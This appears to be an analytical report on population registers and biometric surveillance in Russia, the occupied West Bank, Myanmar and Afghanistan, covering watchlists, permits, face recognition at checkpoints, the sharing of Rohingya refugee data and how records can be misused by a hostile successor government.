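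The phrase "trust level" appears in an official document, but Meduza's *Russia is racing to assign every visitor a ‘trust level’* (2026) explains that in the ministry's draft the level depends on whether the state has the person's photograph and fingerprints. This sounds more like verifying an online account than judging someone's character. Konsu Group's summary of the final rules doesn't mention a behaviour score either, though it gives only examples of what the file contains.

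Memorial's best evidence of a rating comes from Moscow. Troitskiy told Radio Svoboda that the city has been testing a "traffic light" since 2024, which shows police green, yellow or red when they scan a migrant's card (Торочешникова, 2026, *Тест на мигрантах. ФСБ запускает тотальный цифровой надзор*). According to the mayor, green means the person is free to go, yellow means there are questions and red means the police want them. Troitskiy believes AI assigns the colours and that contact with human rights groups might turn someone yellow, but he also said that one can only guess at the criteria. Fixed rules could produce all three colours, for example red for anyone on a wanted list and yellow for anyone whose permit is about to expire.

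The dates cast doubt on the claim about the register. The register was blocking accounts almost 17 months before the profile's rules took effect, so it cannot have depended on the finished profile at first. The ministry may have connected the two since.

Another part of the system, face matching, very probably uses learned models. Kolokoltsev said that in the first half of 2026 biometric identification had found nearly 60,000 people who were barred from entering Russia, according to Интерфакс's *Колокольцев* (2026). The figure does not show how many travellers the software matched to someone else's ban.

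| Feature | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One file per foreigner | Running since December 2026 | Interior Ministry announcement |
| Biometric matching against entry bans | Running | Interior Ministry figures |
| "Trust level" based on available biometrics | Proposed in a draft decree | The draft's text |
| AI for "big data processing" | Planned | Official migration policy for 2026–2030 |
| Moscow's traffic-light rating | Apparently in use | The mayor's remarks, with no published criteria |
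| Neural networks that score trustworthiness | Inferred | Memorial's analysis |

*On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, by Troitskiy, describes the plan for AI in the state's migration policy. Memorial is therefore right that the state is moving toward AI, and a file with so much personal data would make a scoring model easy to build. But Memorial has not shown that such a model already decides who loses a bank account. Secrecy prevents it from proving this, and also keeps affected people from finding out whether a model was used. Troitskiy expects that a lawyer who asks for the grounds of a listing will be told only that this is how the system works.

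### The electronic draft register

The second register that restricts people automatically applies to Russia's own citizens. Under the old system, officials had to hand a draft summons to a man in person, and many men avoided service by living away from their registered address. Putin signed a law in April 2023 to close this gap. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency, sets out how an electronic summons works:

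1. An enlistment office enters the summons in the register. From that day the man may not leave Russia.
2. Seven days later, the law treats the summons as delivered.
3. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date in the summons, he also loses the right to drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or register as a sole trader.

The restrictions apply whether or not a man has opened the message containing his summons. The exit ban starts before the summons is legally delivered, so he can be barred from leaving Russia for a week before the law treats him as having received it.

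The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* instead describes the travel ban as a penalty for failing to report. The one well-described case at the Belarusian border fits the EUAA's version, because the man's appointment date had not yet passed.

The system spread gradually, and by the end of October 2025 lawyers had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions. Border guards stopped some men at airports but let others through because the summons did not show up on their screens. The authorities had not yet applied the later penalties, such as the driving ban.

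The restrictions should end when the man reports to the enlistment office. That is simple for someone who only missed a message, but for someone summoned by mistake, perhaps because the office lost his medical exemption, the fastest way to regain the right to travel is to visit the people who can draft him. It may also be hard to tell which office to visit. In September 2025 a man reportedly could not fly out of Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and his paperwork did not name the office that had imposed the ban. A group that helps conscientious objectors had doubts about whether the case was genuine.

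### Belarus enforces the ban

Russians can travel to Belarus without passing full border controls, so for a time a man with an exit ban could fly abroad from Minsk. In April 2026 a man from St. Petersburg tried this route to Georgia and Armenia, and Belarusian border guards stopped him. At the start of the month he had received a notice to attend a medical examination on 29 April, and the exit ban had appeared in the register automatically. Meduza's *Belarus says it bars Russian military draftees from crossing its border* reports that this was the first known case of its kind.

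Belarus's border committee confirmed that Belarus and Russia share a database of people who may not leave. An official said that guards stop Russians who are in the database and let the rest through, and referred "all questions" to Russia. Human rights activists think Russia has begun adding its conscription data to the shared database, which would explain why men had got through before.

The St. Petersburg man's ban may have been correct under Russian law, but a mistaken ban would also stop a traveller in Minsk, and the guards there do not offer to investigate. Unlike the countries that share the EU's border database, Belarus enforces Russia's bans but leaves any correction to Russia. A Russian stopped in Minsk has to contest the ban with the Russian authorities, and may have to return to Russia to do so.

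### Ukrainians in occupied territory

Russia also applies its rules on citizenship and residence in the parts of Ukraine it occupies. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and declared permanent residents to be Russian citizens unless they refused within a month. In 2022 it announced the annexation of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, parts of which Ukraine still held. Russia says the residents chose to join it in referendums. Most states reject those votes as illegitimate, and 143 countries voted to condemn the annexation at the UN General Assembly in October 2022.

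In the four regions, people had to apply for a Russian passport. A decree of April 2023 gave them until 1 July 2024, after which Russia would treat anyone without one as a foreigner. Another decree, in March 2025, told Ukrainians who had no status under Russian law to obtain one or leave by 10 September that year. A woman who has lived in Melitopol all her life can therefore become an illegal migrant there under Russian law. The ministry could then list her in the register of controlled persons and block her bank account under the register's general rules. Correcting data errors would not help her, because the entry would be accurate under Russian law and she disputes Russia's right to classify her at all.

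Refusing a Russian passport has been difficult because residents without one have struggled to get pensions, medical care and work. Russia presses Ukrainians to become its citizens, whereas Israel treats most Palestinians in the West Bank as non-citizens who need permits. International law forbids an occupier to make residents swear allegiance to it or serve in its armed forces. If a Ukrainian man takes a Russian passport to keep his job, the ministry can no longer put him on the register of controlled persons, because he is not a foreigner. But an enlistment office can now send him a summons and bar him from leaving.

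## The West Bank: population register, permits and face recognition

In the West Bank, two authorities keep registers of the same people. The Palestinian Authority, which runs civil affairs in the main Palestinian towns, issues identity cards and passports. Israel, which has occupied the territory since 1967, keeps its own copy of the register, which its soldiers and border officers rely on. Soldiers at a checkpoint may therefore reject the papers of a Palestinian whose birth or change of address appears only in the Palestinian register.

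Both registers are ordinary databases, and as far as outsiders can tell, officials decide on permits without a learned model. The Israeli army also uses face recognition, which does rely on learned models, to link people in the city of Hebron to their files.

### Two copies of one register

Israel built the population register from a census in September 1967, soon after it captured the West Bank and Gaza. The census counted 954,898 Palestinians and left out at least 270,000 who had fled or were abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *Forget About Him, He's Not Here* (2012). One of those abroad was Muhammad N., from Gaza, who was at university in Cairo. For decades he could enter his birthplace only as a visitor, for up to three months. In 2007 Israel registered him, his daughter and one of his sons, but not his wife or another son.

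In 1995 Israel agreed to hand the population register over to the new Palestinian Authority. Under *The Israeli-Palestinian Interim Agreement on the West Bank and the Gaza Strip*, part of the Oslo agreements, the Authority maintains the register and issues documents, but must tell Israel about every change so that Israel can keep its own register up to date.

| Change | Terms of the 1995 agreement | Reported practice |
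|---|---|---|
| Identity card or passport | The Authority issues it and sends Israel the details | It works only if Israel accepts the holder's entry |
| Child under 16 with a resident parent | The Authority may register the child | Israel accepts births in the territory but has often blocked children born abroad |
| New address | The Authority informs Israel | Israel has refused most moves from Gaza to the West Bank since 2000 |
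| Residency for a spouse from abroad | Needs Israel's prior approval | Israel largely stopped giving approval in 2000 |

The text requires only notice for a new address, but the practice is stricter. Israel has mostly continued to register births, so *Israeli Military Proclamation Number 7* (1995), a note by the Israeli legal aid group HaMoked, is too broad in stating that Israel does not recognise the Palestinian Authority's changes. Still, Israel can reject or alter any entry, according to *Rights Based on IDs* (2024), a Heinrich Böll Foundation report that is highly critical of Israeli policy.

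The Palestinian Authority's limited control over the population register became clear in May 2020, when it stopped sending updates to Israel in protest at Israeli plans to annex parts of the West Bank. Palestinian officials kept registering births, but Israel's computers had no record of the children. More than 25,000 babies could not travel abroad, according to the Palestinian newspaper Al-Manar (2026). The Authority resumed the updates in November.

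A wrong registered address can separate a family. Abdullah Alsaafin, a journalist born in Gaza, lived in the West Bank with his wife and four children, but Israel listed him as a Gaza resident. When he visited Gaza in August 2009 on his British passport, Israeli officials refused to let him go home. Israel had also changed his wife's registered address to Gaza without warning. In June 2011, after an Israeli rights group intervened, Israel listed her and their eldest son as West Bank residents, but five months later it changed the son's address back to Gaza.

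About 35,000 people from Gaza were living in the West Bank without valid permits, according to Israeli military records that Human Rights Watch cites. Military orders in force since 2010 class them as "infiltrators", and soldiers who stop them at a checkpoint can send them to Gaza. The army did this to at least 94 people between 2004 and 2010.

Couples seeking family reunification have to wait for political conditions to change. From 2000 to 2005, the Palestinian Authority passed on more than 120,000 requests that Israel did not process. Israel processed about 33,000 requests between 2007 and 2009 as a gesture during peace talks. In 2021, according to Al-Manar, it gave identity numbers to 1,200 people and approved 2,800 moves from Gaza to the West Bank.

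Israel attributes the freeze to the collapse of its relations with the Authority after the second Palestinian uprising began in September 2000. Palestinian armed groups killed hundreds of Israeli civilians during the uprising, so Israel had good reason to check who was moving in. But Israel has also told its High Court that the register is a political matter, and the court dismissed petitions without considering the individual rights at stake. A woman who wants to live with her husband may have to wait for the next round of negotiations even if she poses no danger.

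In October 2026 the Palestinian civil affairs authority began registering West Bank cardholders in Gaza who want to return, according to the Palestinian news agency Safa, but the authority cannot let anyone through an Israeli crossing.

### Permits and refusals

Most Palestinians with a West Bank identity card need a permit to enter Israel or East Jerusalem, which Israel has annexed. The Civil Administration, the branch of Israel's military that handles civilian matters, issues these permits. Applicants have to give a reason, typically work, a medical appointment or a visit to a consulate, according to The New Arab (2024). Some Palestinians also need permits to reach their own homes or land near Israel's separation barrier. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) puts the number of permit types at more than 100.

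Liaison offices pass the applications to Israeli bodies including the army, the police and the Shin Bet (the internal security service). If the Shin Bet objects to someone, the Civil Administration usually cites security without giving the evidence.

Israel also withdraws permits from whole groups, regardless of what it knows about the individuals. In June 2016, after an attack, it froze more than 80,000 permits for visits during Ramadan. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it closed the crossings to nearly everyone, and 150,000 Palestinians who worked in Israel or in Israeli settlements lost their jobs.

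A refused applicant can ask the Civil Administration to reconsider and then petition an Israeli court, so the Heinrich Böll Foundation is not quite right to call these decisions impossible to appeal. But the state can show the judge secret intelligence in private, so the applicant's lawyer has to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence.

A ban on a whole group is even harder to challenge. The High Court upheld a ban on all registered Gaza residents studying at West Bank universities. It accepted that screening students individually would probably lead to more terrorism.

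The available figures show how many permits Israel issued, but not how many refusals it later reversed. Israel issued about 64,000 permits in 1999 for people outside the population register to enter the West Bank and Gaza, and 192 in the ten months after November 2000. A fall that steep reflects a change of policy rather than thousands of separate findings that someone was dangerous.

People without permits still cross, often to work. In October 2026 Israeli police arrested 155 holders of West Bank ID cards in Beit Hanina, north of Jerusalem, for entering the city illegally, and planned to send them back. Silwanic's *Israeli police arrest 155 Palestinians holding West Bank ID cards* (2026), from a local Palestinian information centre, reports tens of thousands of such arrests over three years.

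### Blue Wolf, Red Wolf and the database behind them

Soldiers who stopped a Palestinian used to call an operations room, where someone looked the person up in a database called Wolf Pack, and the person could wait a long time for the answer. A former soldier told The Washington Post that the database covered virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating (reprinted in Stars and Stripes, 2021). The army has not explained how it sets the rating.

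| System | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Pack | Database | Stores files on West Bank Palestinians |
| Blue Wolf | Phone app with face recognition | Lets patrols photograph people and look them up |
| Red Wolf | Face recognition at checkpoints in Hebron | Identifies people as they enter |
| White Wolf | Phone app that scans identity cards | Lets security volunteers check Palestinians entering a settlement |

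A sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation, that he added people to Blue Wolf on a patrol that had orders to collect ten faces.

1. He stopped someone in the street and asked for an identity card.
2. He entered the card's number in the app and photographed the card.
3. He photographed the person's face, and the app stored it with the number.

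One soldier photographed young men but left out women and shopkeepers. Nobody refused, and he assumed people understood that they could not. Another soldier told The Washington Post about photographing children and old women, who often resisted. Units competed to take the most pictures, for prizes such as a night off.

Once a face is on file, a new photograph can bring up the person's profile. The app then shows green to let the person pass, yellow to detain them or red to arrest them.

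Red Wolf uses fixed cameras. Another soldier's testimony to Breaking the Silence explains what happens at the checkpoint:

1. About ten cameras photograph everyone who enters.
2. If the system knows the face, the soldier's screen can turn green before the person shows a card.
3. If it does not, the soldier types in the card number and can attach it to the photograph, so that the system recognises the person next time.
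4. On green, the soldier does a security check and presses a button to open the turnstile. On yellow, the soldier phones for instructions. On red, the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to make an arrest.

The soldier said a red result had never come up and attributed yellow results to a computer bug. People without a card had to turn back.

Soldiers call the third step "teaching" the system, and Amnesty describes it as training the algorithm. The testimony fits a simpler process, in which the soldier adds a labelled photograph to the gallery without changing the underlying model.

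Residents and aid workers told Amnesty that from 2019 soldiers summoned people living near Checkpoint 56, the busiest crossing point in the area, and took several pictures of each person's face. Those who refused could no longer get to their homes.

In 2019 the army announced kiosks at the main crossings into Israel that scan a Palestinian's card and face to check for a permit. Because the card supplies the person's number, the system probably compares the face only with that person's record. By 2024 permit holders also had to scan their faces on the way back, which would show Israel who had stayed too long.

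### What witnesses saw and what Amnesty inferred

Amnesty interviewed 21 Palestinians, seven of them in Hebron, and used soldiers' testimony from Breaking the Silence. Its claims do not all have equally good support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint 56 has at least 24 cameras and other sensors outside | Amnesty's own observation |
| Blue Wolf shows three colours | Five former soldiers and a screenshot |
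| Red Wolf can recognise people before they show a card | A commander, two other members of the military and residents |
| Red Wolf draws on Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf | Inferred from the similar information they display |
| Software may decide alone who passes | Inferred partly from residents' suspicions |

The last claim is the weakest, because in the soldier's account a person presses the button and a yellow signal leads to a phone call. A soldier may still follow the colour without thinking, as American police might with an app that shows them only an instruction.

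Amnesty did not speak to Israeli officials during its research, citing the risk of leaks and danger to its staff. It wrote to the government about two weeks before publication and had received no reply when the report came out. The army told reporters in 2021 that its security operations were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. In 2023 it said it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while trying to limit the harm to daily life, according to Jordan News. Both times it declined to discuss its capabilities, though a 2021 recruitment brochure had named Blue Wolf.

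In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, describes the upload as part of a longer history of using such technology to restrict Palestinian movement. It is unclear whether the system was ever used or where all the pictures came from (BriefTea, *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*), so the photographs cannot yet serve as evidence about the checkpoints in Hebron.

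### What an occupier may do

The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to maintain public order and civil life, and to respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows necessary measures of control and security. It forbids collective punishment, the forcible transfer of residents and the settlement of the occupier's own civilians in the territory.

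An occupier may keep a population register and require people to carry identity cards. The dispute is about how far it can use those records to restrict people. Human Rights Watch argues that each restriction must address a specific threat, which would rule out freezing all spouses' applications. Israel replies that only the law of war applies in the territory, not its human rights obligations.

The International Court of Justice has rejected Israel's position. In 2004 it found that the permit regime connected with the barrier violated international law. In 2024 it advised that Israel's presence in the territory is itself unlawful and that its restrictions on movement discriminate against Palestinians. Israel rejects the 2024 opinion, which is not binding.

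Whether face recognition is justified depends largely on how it is used. The sergeant sometimes looked up a man's photograph before going to arrest him, which serves an ordinary security purpose and may save a neighbour from being arrested by mistake. A photography competition is much harder to call necessary, because it rewards soldiers for the number of faces they photograph, not for finding anyone dangerous. Amnesty wants to ban all face recognition that searches for a person among many, because it considers indiscriminate surveillance disproportionate in every case.

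Israel could answer that many of the Palestinians who carried out stabbings from 2015 onwards had no known link to an armed group, so the army could not tell in advance whom to photograph. This is a serious argument for a large gallery, but a man with no record would normally show up green at the turnstile. Face recognition might help to find him after an attack, or once an informer had named him, but it could not reveal what he was planning.

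In the part of Hebron under Israeli control, about 800 Israeli settlers live among some 33,000 Palestinians. The army says many of its restrictions there are needed to protect the settlers. Most governments consider the settlements illegal, but Israel's High Court held in 2005 that the army may protect Israelis living in the West Bank whether or not their settlements are lawful. The settlers' lives deserve protection, but the army could also protect them without restricting their neighbours by moving the settlers out, as it did in Gaza in 2005.

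### The charge of discrimination

Only Palestinian residents have to use the Hebron checkpoints, and settlers use other roads. The databases hold data only on Palestinians. Amnesty calls this "automated apartheid". Apartheid is a system in which one racial group dominates another. Israel rejects the accusation and cites security. In the first months of 2023, Palestinian attackers killed 19 Israelis, and Israeli forces killed at least 100 Palestinians, many of them during gunfights.

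Foreign visitors can generally move around the West Bank without these permits, even though they are not Israeli citizens either, so citizenship does not fully explain the difference in treatment. The threat of attacks explains more of it, but settlers also attack Palestinians. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, said the army never seems to use its cameras to identify those attackers. If the aim were simply to prevent violence in the city, the face recognition gallery would include settlers suspected of it.

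### What better accuracy would change

More accurate software would prevent some harm. The army has not published the size of Red Wolf's gallery or any error rates, but in a large gallery even rare false matches add up, and one could lead to the arrest of a man who looks like a wanted person. A more reliable system would also shorten waits. Amro said that crossing stops when the technology fails.

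Many of the complaints from Hebron do not involve misidentification. Eyad, who lives near the Ibrahimi mosque, told Amnesty that soldiers can tell residents they are not in the database and keep them from going home. A better camera would not add the missing entry. In other cases, better matching would make the exclusion more reliable. An activist said that about ten members of his group cannot enter one area and that soldiers throw them out when they recognise them.

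Two activists also recalled that residents used to get through because a bored soldier half recognised them. A soldier's mood was a poor safeguard, and the software's quick green light is better for people with permission to pass, but those without it lose a chance of leniency and get no hearing instead.

Even software that worked perfectly would apply whatever the register and the permit rules contain. If Alsaafin's wife reached a checkpoint while Israel had her registered in Gaza, a correct match would identify her as an infiltrator in the town where she lived. She would gain more from Israel accepting changes of address when the Palestinian Authority reported them, as the 1995 agreement already allows, than from better software.

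## Registers that pass to new rulers: Myanmar and Afghanistan

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government on 1 February 2021, and the Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August that year. Both took over records that earlier governments had collected for ordinary purposes, such as issuing identity cards, registering phones and paying soldiers.

Most of these records are in ordinary databases that officials search by name or number. Some of the cameras and scanners used alongside these databases compare faces using machine learning. Rights groups say this technology helps Myanmar's security forces decide whom to arrest at checkpoints, but there is little evidence for this.

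### What Myanmar's army inherited and added

Before the coup, most citizens carried a handwritten card, and township offices kept the files on paper. The elected government had begun to build digital systems. It made people register their SIM cards in 2016–17 and again in 2019–20, and began installing "Safe City" cameras in the largest cities. In late 2019 it was seeking bids for a biometric database of phone users, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar to introduce mandatory biometric data collection for massive national database*.

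In 2022 the army's immigration ministry began typing the old paper records into a national database. An immigration officer quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) said staff often had to guess what was written on the forms. The ministry then began scanning the fingerprints, face and irises of people over ten. Each person gets a Unique Identification document (UID), a paper slip with a QR code and a ten-digit number.

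About 7 million people had given biometrics by August 2023, according to Htaike Htaike Aung's *Myanmar Military Junta's Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years* (2025). Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026), an analysis by a researcher in Singapore, says the ministry had digitised 52 million biometric records by late 2023. That is probably a mistake, because Htaike Htaike Aung gives 52 million as the number of typed-up personal records. The number of people who have given biometrics has surely grown, because nobody has been able to apply for a passport without a UID since May 2024. A new passport law in March 2026 also requires applicants to submit their UID, according to EngageMedia's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026).

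The ministry told CNI News' *CNI Interview* (2026) that the UID makes economic life easier, lets online services verify their users and allows offices to share data. Some people do benefit, such as those who lose their cards. The immigration officer said that a replacement used to require searching a storage room for the original file, and now takes one computer search.

### Checkpoints, hotels and homes

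In March 2025 police began using tablets at highway checkpoints to look travellers up in the national database, which marks people wanted for arrest. They had been doing this at airports and passport offices since at least 2023. Burmese media call the tool the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System, or PSMS.

A former medical student told Frontier Myanmar that in May 2025 a policeman checked identity cards on her bus, typing the details into a tablet. She was afraid that the database listed her because she had left university to join the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), in which public employees and students refused to work or study under the army. The policeman checked only young passengers from regions where the resistance is strong, and then let the bus go.

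Officials also run the checks at hotels, stations and ports and, since December 2025, in homes in Yangon. In November 2026 a resident told the exiled broadcaster DVB that during one check, soldiers, police and immigration staff entered homes, photographed everyone there and compared their papers with data on a tablet. Residents said the checks increase whenever the army is about to train a new group of conscripts.

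### Counting the arrests

The best-known figure is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Frontier Myanmar, citing the newspaper Eleven Media, attributes all of them to police in Mandalay Region. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar gives the same number but describes it as the military's count for a nationwide system. If Frontier Myanmar is right, the national total was higher. The 1,657 also included people wanted for common crimes and alleged deserters, so the figure does not show how many political opponents the system caught.

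No newer total seems to be available. DVB's *တာချီလိတ်လေဆိပ်၌ PSMS စနစ်ဖြင့် အမျိုးသမီး ၁ ဦးကို စစ်တပ်က ဖမ်းဆီး*, an August 2026 report about a woman arrested at an airport, still cites "more than 1,600". ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) reports over 20,000 detentions since 2024, but those were for online posts.

The watchlist is probably far longer than the list of arrests. The Spring Revolution Database, a group that documents the army's abuses, puts the watchlist at about 50,000 people, according to Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026). That would be about one in every 1,000 people in the national database.

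### Whether PSMS is AI

Human Rights Myanmar says that PSMS can identify people from their faces alone and that the images of the 1,657 people matched the database. Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were in practice just checking personal details against the database by hand.

Most detailed accounts of individual checks fit Frontier Myanmar's version:

- In Shan State, soldiers scanned a student's identity card and a list of accusations appeared, according to SHAN's *Digital ID Scan at Checkpoint Leads to Arrest of University Student*.
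- At a border bridge in Tachileik, an officer typed in a man's number and showed him the words "Black List", as BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* reports.
- In Mawlamyine, soldiers looked up a young man's card number on their phones, according to Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025).

All of these checks can be done without face recognition. The rights groups' wording is also sometimes cautious. Htaike Htaike Aung writes that PSMS "is assessed to be" face recognition combined with a camera network. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar's repressive use of AI to counter "terrorism"* (2025) describes linking faces to phone records as a "potential" function in a table.

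Officials photograph people during household checks and at one checkpoint on the old Yangon–Mandalay road, according to the Myanmar Internet Project's *Digital Oppression Issues from November 2025 to January 2026* (2026). A security specialist told a researcher writing for Fulcrum that automated matches of names, numbers and faces seemed to have supported the arrests. But an industry insider told the same researcher that the system was not yet fully integrated and that officials still compiled watchlists by hand.

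Reports also disagree about who supplied the software. Some name Russia, others name the Chinese company Huawei, and Mizzima names both. In 2021 Huawei said that the face recognition on Myanmar's street cameras was not its own, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar*.

On this evidence, PSMS is mainly a rule-based lookup, possibly with face matching in some places. The method affects who is arrested by mistake. If soldiers compared the faces of 10,000 travellers with a watchlist of 50,000 people, a false match rate of one in a million would flag about 490 travellers who are not on the list, and a rate of one in 100 million would flag about five. A search by card number does not confuse lookalikes, but it repeats any mistake a clerk made when copying the old form. A search by name alone could be worse than either, because most people in Myanmar have no family name and many share the same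 given names.

It also affects what opponents of the system can do. A mask may stop a street camera from recognizing someone, but it does not help a person who has to hand over a card. Stopping foreign companies from selling face recognition to the army would not end the checkpoint searches either, because ordinary database software can run them.

### People stopped, refused or accused

The man at Tachileik had taken part in the CDM. The officer did not arrest him but would not let him leave the country. Officials accused the 25-year-old student of sending money to an armed resistance group through a payment app in 2022, and police charged her with financing terrorism. According to SHAN's source, she had not known about the accusation or who had made it. The card scan probably identified her correctly, but it could not show whether she had sent the money.

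Clear cases of PSMS mistaking one person for another are hard to find, perhaps because journalists can rarely interview people in custody. But gaps in the database have caused problems. One man could not replace his lost card because the database had no identity number for his grandfather, who died in 1956. Staff overlooked such gaps when the files were on paper. The man paid an immigration officer a bribe of 250,000 kyats (about $57) and had a new card within a month.

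People can also pay bribes to find out whether they are on the watchlist. A teacher in the CDM paid a broker about $16 to look him up and learned that his record did not mention the movement. The ministry's official remedy is a phone number where travellers can report demands for money at checkpoints, but a person accused of terrorism cannot use it to contest the entry.

The army can restrict people by origin without using PSMS. BNI's *Women traveling to Tachileik stopped at junta checkpoint without clear reason* reports that people whose cards came from certain areas, including all of Rakhine State, had to get letters from their ward office and the police for every trip. BNI's *Man Arrested Because He Comes From Arakan State*, which uses Rakhine's older name, reports that militiamen at a bridge beat and detained a young man because his card showed he was from the state.

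### How refugees' data went back to Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine whom Myanmar generally does not accept as citizens. More than 800,000 have fled to Bangladesh since 2016 to escape what Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) calls crimes against humanity and acts of genocide.

In June 2018 Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. Staff recorded their families and home villages, took photographs, and scanned fingerprints and irises. Each refugee over 12 got a Smart Card, which they needed for food and other aid. Bangladesh then used the data to ask Myanmar which refugees it would take back. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with photographs, thumbprint images and other details. Myanmar reportedly agreed to the return of about 42,000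 people, or 5%.

UNHCR says its staff asked every refugee whether the agency could share their data with aid partners in Bangladesh and, separately, with Myanmar to check if they were eligible to return. The agency says people who refused to let their data go to Myanmar could still get a card.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 of them said nobody had mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar when they registered. Three learned of it only after giving their details. One man found on his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" for him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered the question said he felt he could not refuse because he needed the card. Later, 21 of the 24 found they were on lists of refugees Myanmar had cleared for return, and all 21 hid in other camps for fear of being sent back. By June 2021, Bangladesh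 had not forced anyone in the camps to return.

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said that it had explained every purpose, that the vast majority of refugees had agreed and that it had put nobody at risk. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) called registration critical to getting refugees assistance and protection. UNHCR also had a good reason to help establish where people came from, because most Rohingya have no papers proving that they are from Myanmar, and a future government could refuse to let them return without such proof.

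Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish how many of some 800,000 refugees gave proper consent. But an English-only receipt is a poor way to tell people what they have agreed to, and UNHCR did not say how many had refused. Its staff had said publicly in 2018 that the registration was not linked to repatriation, though UNHCR later said a news agency had quoted one of these statements selectively. UNHCR's policy required a full assessment of the data risks before it signed the sharing agreement, but staff told Human Rights Watch they had carried out only several smaller ones.

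As in Kenya, people had registered to get aid, and a government used the records for another purpose. The Rohingya faced a further danger because many of the lists went to Myanmar before the coup, and the army that had driven most of them out now controls the ministries that received their names. Refugees who withdraw their consent today cannot get those copies back.

### What the Taliban took over

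The United States and its allies paid for much of the record-keeping of the Afghan government that fell in 2021. MIT Technology Review described the main systems that August:

| System | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan Personnel and Pay System | About 500,000 soldiers and police | Paying wages |
| Interior Ministry biometric database | Perhaps 8.1 million records, an unconfirmed figure | Checking applicants for jobs and documents |
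| Electronic identity card (e-tazkira) | About 6.2 million applications | Proving identity |

Commanders had been collecting wages for "ghost soldiers" who did not exist, so the payroll system linked each salary to a biometric record, which made this harder. But the system had at least 40 fields per person, including a recruit's favourite fruit and the names of his father, uncles, grandfathers and two tribal elders who had vouched for him. Records stayed in the system after a soldier left, and there was no policy for deleting them, even if the Taliban won.

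The Taliban gained control of the ministries that ran these systems. The Intercept reported that the Taliban also seized some of the American military's handheld scanners. The scanners may have been less useful than the ministries' databases, because the American military kept its main biometric database in the United States.

It is much less clear how the Taliban have used the biometric data. In 2016, before they took Kabul, Afghan media reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses and used a fingerprint reader to look for members of the security forces. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews that the Taliban might already have used the captured systems against some people. That is a reason for concern but does not prove that a database search led to any particular killing.

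The evidence about simpler records is better. Human Rights Watch found in November 2021 that the Taliban had used employment files left by the old government to identify people for arrest and execution. It also found that the Taliban had told former soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, then detained and killed some of those who came. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by the end of June 2023, despite the amnesty Taliban leaders had announced. Neighbours and informers could have identified many of the victims without any register.

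The Taliban have kept the electronic identity card and resumed issuing it after they took power. A former soldier who wants a passport therefore has to give his details to a government that may still have his payroll record.

### Designing for a successor

The features that make a register useful to its builders are often the ones that make it dangerous under someone else:

| Design choice | Benefit | What a hostile successor can do |
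|---|---|---|
| One central database | Quick replacement of lost cards, fewer duplicates | Look up anyone in the country from a checkpoint |
| Ethnicity or place of origin | Recognition for minorities, proof of origin for refugees | Pick out a whole group |
| Names of relatives and guarantors | Identification of people without papers, protection against infiltrators | Put pressure on the family of someone in hiding |
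| Permanent records | Audits and pension claims | Find people who left their jobs years ago |

Scattering the data does not fully protect people. Researchers at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American military scanners on eBay in 2022. One still held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. A central server outside Afghanistan would have protected those people better.

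Deleting everything before a new ruler arrives could also do great harm. Afghans would have lost proof of who they were, and the Rohingya's experience shows how hard it is to claim a right to return without it. Deleting a payroll database would do less harm. Former soldiers might lose evidence for a pension, but they would remain Afghan citizens without a government record of their grandfathers' names.

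An emergency order to delete the payroll might have come too late, because Kabul fell within a day and the president fled. Automatic deletion would not have required an order. If the system had erased the details of a recruit's relatives and guarantors once he passed his background check, and the rest of his record two years after he left, a policeman who resigned in 2017 would no longer have been in it when the Taliban arrived.
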